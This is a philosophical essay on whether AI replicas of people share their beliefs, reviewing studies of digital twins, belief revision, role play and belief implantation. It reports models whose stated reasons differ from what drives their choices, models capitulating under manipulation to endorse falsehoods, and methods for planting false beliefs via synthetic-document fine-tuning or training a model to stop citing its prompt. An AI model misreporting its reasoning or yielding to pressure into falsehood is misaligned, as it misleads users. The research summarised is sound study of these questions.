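Language models could have a version of Juliet's problem, in which their stated priorities do not fit their choices. Freedman and Toni tested for this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026). They gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs, and rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients adhere to the treatment. Neither option was better on all four. The model had to pick the drug that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. Other versions of the task concerned public policies and software.

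Freedman and Toni then worked out each model's priorities from its choices alone. They fitted the formula

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

to its answers on 400 problems in each subject. Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, and d_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute *f*, which is negative if B is better. The weight β_f reflects how much that attribute affects the model's choices. The product β_f · d_f is the attribute's contribution to a particular choice, and the largest contribution in favour of the predicted option is the "driver".

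Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.4 for adherence, and that β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is one level better on safety and two levels better on adherence, and they tie on durability. Efficacy contributes +1.5, safety −1.2 and adherence −0.8, for a total of −0.5. This gives A a probability of about 38%, so the formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety. If the model chooses B but says that adherence mattered most, its stated reason doesn't fit the formula even though its choice does.

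Across eight combinations of model and setting, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the model named was the one driving its choice only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

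Some of the mismatches matter little because two attributes contributed almost equally to the model's choice. In the quarter of cases with the narrowest gap between the top two contributions, the stated reason differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the widest gap. But the remaining mismatches seem to be real. In the 314 cases across three settings where the stated reason and the driver differed, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one or the other. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36%.

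Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have only a weak kind of "superficial belief", limited to decisions of this sort. They used fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, so stronger ones may do better. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models' probability reports predicted their decisions well. The two results are compatible, because a system can accurately report how likely something is and still be wrong about why it chose as it did. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often make this mistake too. A model that is wrong about its reasons may still believe that drug B is better.

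Other experiments come closer to Juliet's case. Freedman and Toni cite Hua Shen and colleagues, who studied mismatches between the values that models state and the actions they choose, and Zhuojun Gu and colleagues, who found substantial differences between models' stated and revealed preferences. The "actions" in all these experiments are still typed answers, so the experiments show that what a text-only system says in general can differ from what it chooses in particular cases.

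A comparison of Marta and her replica should therefore cover their priorities as well as their degrees of belief. A researcher could have both choose between the same pairs of swimming spots, rated for water quality, current, depth and ease of access, and estimate how much weight each gives to each feature. If both say that water quality matters most, but Marta's choices depend mainly on the current and the replica's on water quality, the replica would match what Marta said in her interviews but not the priorities that guide her choices.

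## How closely do existing replicas match the people they copy?

Premise (2) is true of a replica only if its verbal dispositions match those of one particular person. By late 2026 researchers had compared thousands of replicas with their originals, and DigiDan, a replica of Daniel Dennett, was among the first. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023) built it in March 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3, then the most powerful language model OpenAI offered, on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett.

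Dennett wrote a short paragraph in reply to each of ten questions, on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers then collected four answers to each question from DigiDan. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but never selected for quality. A plagiarism checker found no passages resembling the training texts, so DigiDan was not simply quoting.

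Three groups tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had predicted at least 80%. Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog were right 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, who had to spot the "actual human philosopher" without knowing who it was, averaged 1.20 correct answers on 5 questions (24%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

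This was a remarkable result for GPT-3, but it is easy to overstate. The experts who missed Dennett's answer split their votes among four machine answers, so each machine answer got only about 12% of all the experts' votes on average. The experts also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it resembled what Dennett might say. Dennett's own answers averaged 3.73 and DigiDan's averaged 2.34. Some of DigiDan's answers failed on content. One compared treating animals well to treating a stone well, and it averaged 1.20.

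The test falls short of an acquaintance match, because the judges saw only short written answers and could not ask their own questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assume that experts would have reliably identified DigiDan in a real conversation. The test also had no comparison philosopher. Someone else who shares Dennett's general outlook might have fooled a few experts too, so the scores don't show whether DigiDan matched Dennett's own views or only those of his school.

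### The robot question

One of the ten questions was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked DigiDan's answer that some robots already have beliefs and desires, which mentioned the robots of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. Eight picked another DigiDan answer, about chess computers.

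The experts had good reason for their choice. By the standard of predictability that Dennett defended for most of his career, chess computers have beliefs, and he said so. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel explains that Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career, but that only a small part of his writings expressed these later views. DigiDan's answer arguably matched those writings better than Dennett's own answer did.

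Dennett's own position is unclear. His first answer denied that smart machines have beliefs, but in July 2022 he wrote to the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, since he still insisted that chess computers are very limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs about where the pieces are. Perhaps he meant "belief" in a stricter sense in his first answer, or perhaps that answer was partly a joke. Until we know which, we cannot say exactly how far DigiDan's answer was from what he believed.

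A replica can match a person's past writing without matching what the person now believes. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of someone's output over time. Suppose Marta recommended the pool in her columns for twenty-eight years, and has spent the last two warning readers about a new sewage outfall. A replica fine-tuned on all her columns might still recommend the pool. A loyal reader might even think it sounded more like Marta than her recent columns do, although it would be expressing a belief she used to have. Judges who know the person compare a replica with what they expect the person to say, and their expectations can be out of date too.

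Developers could give recent writing more weight, though Schwitzgebel warns that relying heavily on a small amount of text can make the results strange or unstable. Weighting also wouldn't help if Marta had changed her mind but not yet written about it. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett changed his view by thinking further, and that a replica would have to question itself to do the same.

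### A thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared people's survey answers with their replicas' answers on a much larger scale. An automated interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers put each person's full transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. Each person and their replica answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Two weeks later, the people answered the same questions again.

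The replicas gave the same answer as their originals 68.85% of the time. The people repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy is the first figure divided by the second:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The division allows for people's own inconsistency.

The people and their replicas differed on nearly a third of the questions, but the result is often misread. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, for example, reported that their results were "85 percent identical". The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would get about 27% right, for a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Replicas given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency.

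Part of that gain came from answers already in the transcript. In a later analysis, Park and colleagues found that interviewees had stated the answer to about one question in ten and given some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for instance, a model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

The Scientific American journalist also questioned their own replica, made from an interview of this kind. This was an informal acquaintance test with an unusually well-informed judge. The replica guessed correctly that the journalist's family had kept dogs, and its answer about God was close to what the journalist might have said. But it didn't sound like the journalist, and it invented a story about falling onto a table of snacks at a college party. So it may have matched the journalist's view of God while saying false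 things about the journalist's past.

### Better than an average guess?

A replica can match a person's survey answers because it captures that individual or because most people give similar answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 preregistered studies, fixing the outcomes and main measures in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as people's willingness to share a news article or their attitudes to hiring algorithms. Each replica's prompt contained the copied person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

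Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the person's answers and the replica's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If Marta answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her replica answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Replicas given hundreds of a person's answers averaged 0.748, only 0.002 higher than replicas given only demographic information. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

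The full replicas did somewhat better on correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have replicas that also do. Guessing the same answer for everyone would score zero. The full replicas averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic ones. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic replicas might answer 3 for both, while full replicas might answer 3 and 5. Every replica is off by one point, but only the full replicas put the two people in the right order.

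Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated each person's correlation across questions. Someone who gave the average American's answer to every question could score well on that measure without knowing anything about the individual.

The typical answer for someone with a person's profile can be a better guide to that person's answers than a language model's replica. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built replicas of 14,000 Europeans from their survey profiles and put 15 attitude questions to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They also estimated the typical answer for a person with each profile. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The typical answer correlated 0.44 with the actual person's answer.

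Asking the models the same questions again did not recover what was distinctive about each person. The variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that could not be explained by their profiles. If Marta's replica answers as a typical retired swimmer from her town would, it will miss the opinions that set her apart from them, however many times the visitor asks.

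Those replicas used small models and fairly short profiles. The strongest recent evidence for replicas comes from a late 2026 revision of the interview study. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and combined each person's interview with their survey answers, leaving out the questions being tested. The table compares the results. In the column for an average guess, the interview study's figures come from predicting the sample mean for everybody, and Peng and colleagues' figure comes from a model with no information about the person.

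| What the researchers measured | Random guess | Average guess | Demographics only | Fullest replica | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same survey answer, Park and colleagues, 2024 | 27% | – | about 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Same survey answer, Park and colleagues, late 2026 (200 people) | – | – | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Error on personality traits, late 2026 (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
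| Error in games for money, late 2026 (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy over 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues (higher is better) | 0.629 | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 | – |

On the attitude survey, the newer replicas clearly reflect the individuals they copy. Their answers matched those of the person 73% of the time and those of a model given no information about the person 64% of the time. Replicas given only demographic information matched the person less often (61%) than they matched that model (75%). If "matches" means giving the same survey answers, premise (2) is fairly close to true of the best replicas, at least on questions like these.

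The results for the games are less favourable. Participants chose, for example, how much money to share with a partner or contribute to a common pool, and real payments depended on their choices. No prompted replica predicted these choices better than the sample mean did. The games are the closest these studies come to a test of conduct, though the replicas only had to state a choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Juliet is an in-between case because of the same gap between words and conduct.

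### Do the answers hang together in the same way?

Even if a replica gets most individual answers right, its answers may relate to one another differently from the person's. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested this with the methods psychologists use to check that a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups. Answers to a standard personality questionnaire usually fall into five clusters, one for each major trait. Some models' replicas reproduced these clusters, but none passed a stricter test, metric invariance, which requires each question to be tied to its trait about as strongly among replicas as among people. More than half of the questions differed significantly.

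In a separate part of the study, accuracy across 17 tasks was 68 to 72%. But for most tasks the correlation between people's answers and their replicas' was below 0.30, and for about half it was no better than chance.

Some mismatches arose because the replicas knew more or reasoned better than the people they copied. People's estimates of the number of African countries tend to shift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. Several models ignored that number and nearly always gave the correct figure, 54. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but fewer than 10% of the replicas did. A replica that knows the right number of countries has a belief that the person it copies may lack, and a developer who wanted a closer match would have to make the model give worse answers.

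Replicas' political opinions also follow ideology more closely than people's do. In the late 2026 interview study, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.38 for the fullest replicas and 0.57 for replicas with only demographic information. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) similarly compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 attitude questions. Suppose Marta is a conservative who wants the state to take over the water company. A replica could answer most political questions as she would and still fail to reproduce this unusual combination of views.

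These are patterns across many people, so they do not directly show which inferences any single replica would make. But they are a reason not to treat agreement on separate answers as agreement on a whole outlook. This matters most for holists such as Davidson.

### From answers to inferences and revisions

A questionnaire records what someone says given what they know now, but a disposition also covers what they would say if they learned something new. A questionnaire about the pool checks whether the replica gives the same answer as Marta, given her present information. If ten pieces of news might each arrive or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states of information, and the questionnaire tests only one. Even if the replica agrees with Marta in that one, it could disagree with her in the other 1,023.

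Marta and the replica may also differ in what they infer. Both may say that the pool is safe, but only Marta may conclude that the scouts can camp beside it. Two parties who agree in all their inferences and revisions will also agree in their present answers, but the reverse is not true, because present answers don't settle most inferences and revisions.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict how people revise their views. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their views again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then received each person's demographic details, personality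 scores and starting view, as well as the same comments, and predicted that person's final view.

Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean in one direction, but their predictions for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. The sixth model's were off by 0.90. The models predicted changes of mind more often than they occurred, but underestimated their size, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been right for everyone who kept their starting view. Without people's starting views, every model failed to predict where they ended up, while demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

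People also revise their beliefs when they find out what others think. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, made replicas of 341 people from an earlier experiment in which each person rated a statement about immigration or fuel from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how much participants changed their ratings and how far their first ratings were from the average of the ratings they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one of them.

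The replicas' changes of mind correlated only weakly with those of the people they copied. Predicting the same average change for everyone would have scored zero, so the replicas captured only a little about individuals.

Both experiments tested only one revision on one topic, which is a small part of a complete verbal match. They also described each person in little detail, and Proma and colleagues used only open models, so a replica with a two-hour interview in its prompt might do better. However, language models have difficulty with persuasion even when they aren't imitating a particular person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight such models agreed only slightly with human judgments of whether an argument changed someone's mind.

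Small errors in updating can also build up. In what Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift", a model that updates imperfectly starts its next update from a view the person does not hold. Its predictions are worst when its starting view is wrong. Marta's replica might match her well in spring. Over the summer, both receive reports of a dry June, a sewage leak and a reassuring statement from the water company, and each report shifts their answers by slightly different amounts. By autumn, the replica's answers about the pool may differ from hers, unless someone has asked Marta again and updated the prompt.

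## Does a replica believe what it says or only perform it?

An actor can say everything a believer would say. Suppose an actor, Ines, is playing Marta in a film. She reads thirty years of columns, spends a month on the riverbank, and learns the part so well that she can improvise. When a visitor to the set asks whether the pool below the weir is safe, Ines answers in character that it is, except for a day or two after heavy rain, but she privately thinks the river is filthy. If Ines can match Marta's speech without sharing her belief, a replica could presumably do the same, and premise (3) would be false.

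A dispositionalist can treat Ines like the liar who stops pretending when nobody is watching. At lunch, she warns the camera crew not to swim, and she has the disposition to give that warning even while she is in character.

An actor stops playing the role when off duty, but a replica of Marta may do nothing except answer questions as her. Anyone who says that the replica is only performing therefore has to explain what performing consists in and how it would show.

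### Two explanations of one answer

When the replica says that the pool is safe, at least two pairs of beliefs and aims would explain its answer:

- It believes that the pool is safe, and it aims to speak truly.
- It believes that Marta would say that the pool is safe, and it aims to say what Marta would say.

The replica is a believer on the first reading and a predictor on the second. Ordinary conversations about the river fit both readings, so to tell them apart we need a case in which Marta is wrong about the water.

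Suppose Marta recently wrote a letter to her newspaper for publication, denying that the pool is safe and asking readers to disregard her columns, but giving no reasons. The developer adds the letter's contents to the replica's instructions, and a visitor then asks about the pool. A replica that only predicts what Marta would say should change its answer, because the letter is excellent evidence of that, but a replica that believes what it says need not, because the letter contains no new information about the water.

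Some invented numbers show how far apart the two could be. The predictor starts out 95% confident that Marta would call the pool safe. It thinks there is a 90% chance of such a letter turning up if she has changed her mind, and a 1% chance if she hasn't, since the letter could be a forgery. After learning of the letter, its confidence that she would call the pool safe should be

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.17.

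The believer starts out 95% confident that the pool *is* safe, based partly on Marta's word and partly on reports from other swimmers and the water company. If those reports alone would make it 85% confident, it can still recommend the pool even if Marta's word no longer counts as evidence.

But if Marta's columns were the replica's only evidence, even a replica that believed what it said should change its answer. The test therefore works best on questions where the original's opinion is weak evidence of the truth. Dennett's replica would be a better subject than Marta's, because someone who accepts compatibilism for the arguments could be astonished to learn that Dennett secretly rejected it and still remain a compatibilist.

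It also matters who hears about the letter. If the visitor mentions it in conversation, a skilled predictor may keep recommending the pool, because Marta would call a letter she did not remember writing a forgery. Putting the news in the instructions instead informs the performer rather than the character, like handing Ines a note between takes.

A replica prompted to answer as Marta would should almost certainly change its answer when it learns that she would have answered differently, because that is what its instructions require. A replica fine-tuned on her columns, with no such instruction, might change its answer or keep it.

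### What if no input separates them?

Suppose the replica matches Marta over every possible input, wherever the developer puts it. Marta doesn't decide what to say about the pool by studying evidence about herself. If a letter like this turned up in her own handwriting, she would be puzzled and keep recommending the pool. The replica would therefore keep recommending it too.

The replica has the dispositions of someone with a belief about the pool, even if we call its belief a very stubborn one about what Marta would say. No letter, diary or testimony from her friends would change that belief, but a report of sewage in the river would change it at once. The belief would also lead the replica to advise against swimming after a storm and to recommend the pool to a nephew who wants to practise. A dispositionalist should therefore say that if the match is complete, there is no difference between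 believing and "only performing", at least as far as verbal dispositions go.

The rest of the profile can still differ. An actor who never broke character might silently think that the river was filthy. Wide dispositionalists, and narrow ones who include cognitive dispositions, count that thought against her sharing Marta's belief. Something similar can happen in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If its hidden reasoning always started with the question of what Marta would say, the replica would reach her conclusions in a way she never does, even if the visitor saw no difference.

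### Masks and mimics

In the theory of dispositions, packing material that stops a fragile glass from breaking *masks* its fragility. A small explosive charge that shatters a steel cup when the cup hits the floor *mimics* fragility, because the cup breaks as a fragile one would but isn't fragile itself. While Ines is in character as Marta, the part masks her own disposition to warn people about the river and mimics Marta's disposition to recommend it. We can find out what each is really disposed to do by unwrapping the glass, removing the charge from the cup, or waiting until Ines drops the part at lunch.

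A general-purpose model might call the pool safe when its prompt contains an interview with Marta, call it deadly when told to answer as her greatest critic would, and recommend asking the council when it has no instructions. Such a model loses the disposition to call the pool safe when the interview is removed. The prompt is therefore like the charge in the cup, and the model itself mimics Marta's belief. If the model has a view of its own, such as that swimming near weirs is dangerous, the prompt may also mask it.

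A prompted replica, however, is the model and the prompt together. That pair is disposed to call the pool safe, just as the cup and the charge together are disposed to shatter. This establishes what has the disposition, but not whether the pair is a believer or a predictor. The pair might still change its answer if told about the letter.

A fine-tuned replica can call the pool safe without any instruction to be Marta. If a visitor tells it to play a villain and it calls the pool deadly, the instruction may only be masking what it would otherwise say. Schwitzgebel's guide that excused failures stay within a narrow range of circumstances helps distinguish masking from mimicry. Masking is the better description if the replica recommends the pool under almost every instruction except the villain's, and mimicry is the better description if it recommends the pool only when told to be Marta.

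### Role play with nobody behind it

The comparison with Ines assumes that a performer has beliefs of her own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, accept that chatbots play roles but reject that assumption. A chatbot's hidden opening text describes a character, and the model continues the conversation in the way that best fits the description. They argue that the character can appear to have beliefs, but the underlying model has none, "not even simulated versions". In their view it is "role-play all the way down", so coaxing the model out of character would not reveal a true voice.

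They also think a model should be compared to an improviser who has not yet decided who the character is, rather than to a scripted actor. At each point, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers.

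The same method could show which details about Marta stay fixed in a replica. If the visitor asks about her first swim and regenerates the answer ten times, the replica may give ten incompatible accounts of her childhood, all consistent with her columns. But if the visitor asks about the pool and the replica calls it safe all ten times, then it recommends the pool whichever version of Marta it goes on to play. So the lack of a single fixed character doesn't by itself show that the replica has no stable disposition about the pool. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue.

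On Shanahan and colleagues' account, a model doesn't believe what it says even when it makes a mistake that looks sincere. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France are the champions, just as an honest person with old news would. They hold that it says this because it is playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018. A dispositionalist may wonder why playing that role rules out having the belief. If the model also reasoned from the claim that France are the champions and dropped it when told about Argentina's win, it would have much of the dispositional profile of the outdated belief.

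In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) later moved some way in this direction. He argued that a simple chatbot lacks belief in the fullest sense because it can't check its words against the world and correct them, and that tools that let it do so gradually close the gap between role play and authenticity. For example, when an agent sends an email for a user, a real email goes out. On this view, Marta's replica would have a better claim to believe that the pool is safe today if it could look up the rainfall and the latest water tests.

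Today's chatbots also have a default character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A prompted replica may therefore involve two layers, with the model simulating an assistant that plays Marta. If so, the predictor reading is natural, because a helpful assistant would treat "answer as Marta would" as a task. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is also an agent beneath the assistant that could stop playing the assistant.

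### A role that never ends

Berger and Dung report a reply from Chalmers, who distinguishes playing a character from *realising* it, which means actually having the character's mental states (quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, in his own discussion). If a model never stops playing a character, and always does what the character would do given the character's beliefs and desires, then describing it as playing a role predicts nothing beyond what ascribing those beliefs and desires predicts. Beliefs provide lasting dispositions of this kind, whereas pretence normally stops, so the model realises the character.

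This reasoning resembles the argument about a match over every input, but real replicas are only partly consistent. How persistent a character must be is an open question, according to Berger and Dung. They also point out that an excellent role-player is by definition hard to tell from the real thing, so success in ordinary conversation supports both hypotheses.

The letter shows that persistence has to mean more than staying in character. A replica could answer as Marta for years and still change its view of the pool whenever somebody published a new biography of her. It would always be playing Marta, but its version of her would keep changing. To realise a character who believes that the pool is safe, it has to keep that belief when it learns something new about Marta.

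*Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 paper, treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. It rejects realisation, arguing that the view cannot explain how training would produce a character's mental states. Dispositionalists can answer that training only has to produce the dispositions. We can test whether it has produced them.

### How much should a lapse count?

Critics often argue that a system that really had an ability would use it across the full range of relevant tasks. If it fails on a few of them, they say, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. In their example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. Perhaps the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers,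 in which case the student only appears to understand arithmetic.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that the strategy can work but that people apply it too quickly. A failure may occur because something interferes with an ability, much as a disposition can be masked. For instance, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", possibly because they receive the word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. People have predictable lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" even though they know that the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about Noah.

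Dispositionalists also have to decide which parts of a profile are central to belief, because this determines which of a model's failures are relevant. If belief by definition includes discomfort at contrary evidence, a model that feels none has no beliefs, but if belief requires only making simple assertions, almost any chatbot has them.

These points allow a replica to count as having a belief despite one odd answer, but they help less when its failures form a pattern. If it abandons the pool whenever a visitor asks it to be agreeable, the best explanation may be that it was aiming to agree all along.

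### Holding a position under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how easily models give up five claims that people treat as fixed points: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model without offering evidence about the claim itself. They argued that it knew nothing except patterns in its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, turned its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

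They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. An earlier supplement by Sokol and colleagues describes how several of the newer models responded to the first round of pressure.

| Model | First round of pressure | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models from October 2025 | Gave in, typically within 3 to 8 turns | Often after rejecting the claim as "absolutely incorrect" or similar |
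| GPT-5.2 | Kept all five claims | Offered to treat a flat Earth as a premise but not as a fact |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept all five claims | Pointed out the manipulation step by step |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept all five claims | Ended one of the conversations |
| GPT-5-mini | Gave up all five | Returned to several of them later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gave up evolution | Took this back when the pressure continued |
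| DeepSeek Reasoner (V3) | Agreed that the Earth is flat | Said it was choosing to trust the user |

In the revised paper, Sokol and colleagues report that every model, including the three that had held out, eventually gave in after further philosophical argument and criticism of its debating tactics. They conclude that the five claims did not work as core beliefs under these conditions. A person who couldn't answer a clever sceptic would probably admit it and still believe that the Earth is round, but none of the models did this when it gave in.

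The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The paper counted a model as capitulating if it did so in even one of five runs, and doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. Nobody tested people with the same conversations. A person can also suspend judgment in a philosophical argument and still hold the belief. David Hume found that his sceptical doubts disappeared over dinner and a game of backgammon. To test whether a model had stopped believing in the Moon landings, one could ask it for a history of space flight and see whether it left them out.

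Some capitulations may have been performances. When Gemini 3 Pro went back to affirming evolution, its answer described the earlier ones as going along with the framework the user had set up. This self-report is weak evidence, but we would expect the recovery if the pressure had masked a belief without removing it. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out unannounced pretence.

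In a small additional test, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality in its instructions. Under extended pressure, it withdrew its commitment to the claim that the Moon landings happened and offered 50% as a stand-in for suspended judgment. This is the most important result for prompted replicas because, although the researchers tried only one claim, it suggests that how firmly a model holds a position can depend on the personality in its prompt. Marta would laugh at a visitor who asked her to prove their friendship by calling the pool deadly. A developer who makes her replica warm and obliging may give it her opinions without her stubbornness. The replica would then neither match her nor meet Schwitzgebel's condition that a belief* should be stable until new evidence comes in.

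### Putting a belief in the prompt or in the weights

Sokol and colleagues tested claims that appeared many times in the models' training data, whereas a replica has to acquire the opinions of the person it copies. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving a model a new belief, using 24 false claims and mostly Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

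In the prompting condition, another model wrote 20 highly persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective. In the training condition, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. (A third method, which edits the weights directly, performed poorly.)

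Prompted and trained models both passed the first set of tests, which checked whether the model used the claim without being reminded of it. A model with the cake belief might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, both kinds of model relied on the false claim in practical tasks. They also used it in more indirect reasoning, so they did much more than recite it. If a replica's prompt makes it say that the pool is safe, we can expect it to plan a swimming lesson on that assumption.

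The second set of tests distinguished the prompted models from the trained ones. In one test, the instructions told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. This gave a model that was only performing a chance to stop. The prompted models often went back to the truth, while the trained models mostly kept the false claim. The same happened when a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and some of the trained models tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning also made little difference to the trained models.

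Training had limits, however. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. This is an in-between case, much like Ellen's belief about Spanish nouns.

For a prompted replica, these results support the predictor reading, since it can apply Marta's opinion widely and still drop it when someone asks what it really thinks. The case that a fine-tuned replica believes what it says is stronger, but the results don't establish it directly. Slocum and colleagues' documents presented each claim in many voices, and their variety was an important reason the belief spread so far. Marta's columns all have one author, so a model trained on them could learn either that the pool is safe or that Marta writes that it is. Her most unusual opinions may also be the hardest to instil, since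 they conflict most with what the model learned from everyone else.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the two methods. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, the model still held its position less well than models trained on one particular fact.

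Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F says so directly, whereas a model that adds "according to the provided facts" is reporting someone else's claim. Similarly, a replica that keeps adding "as Marta would put it" is reporting Marta's views. In a separate comparison, the untrained model went along with a false fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time did it do so without mentioning where the fact came from.

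Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the prompt in its answers or reasoning. Its scores improved, but they warn that it may have learned to stop citing the prompt without believing the facts any more strongly. Similarly, if a developer trained Marta's replica never to mention that it was speaking for her, it would sound more like a believer whether or not it believed any more of what it said, and visitors would lose one of the best clues that it was only predicting her.

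## Could a machine that looks up stored answers share a person's beliefs?

Training a replica to sound more like a believer may change its words without changing much about how it produces them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that talks as sensibly as a person but only looks up sentences that people have stored.

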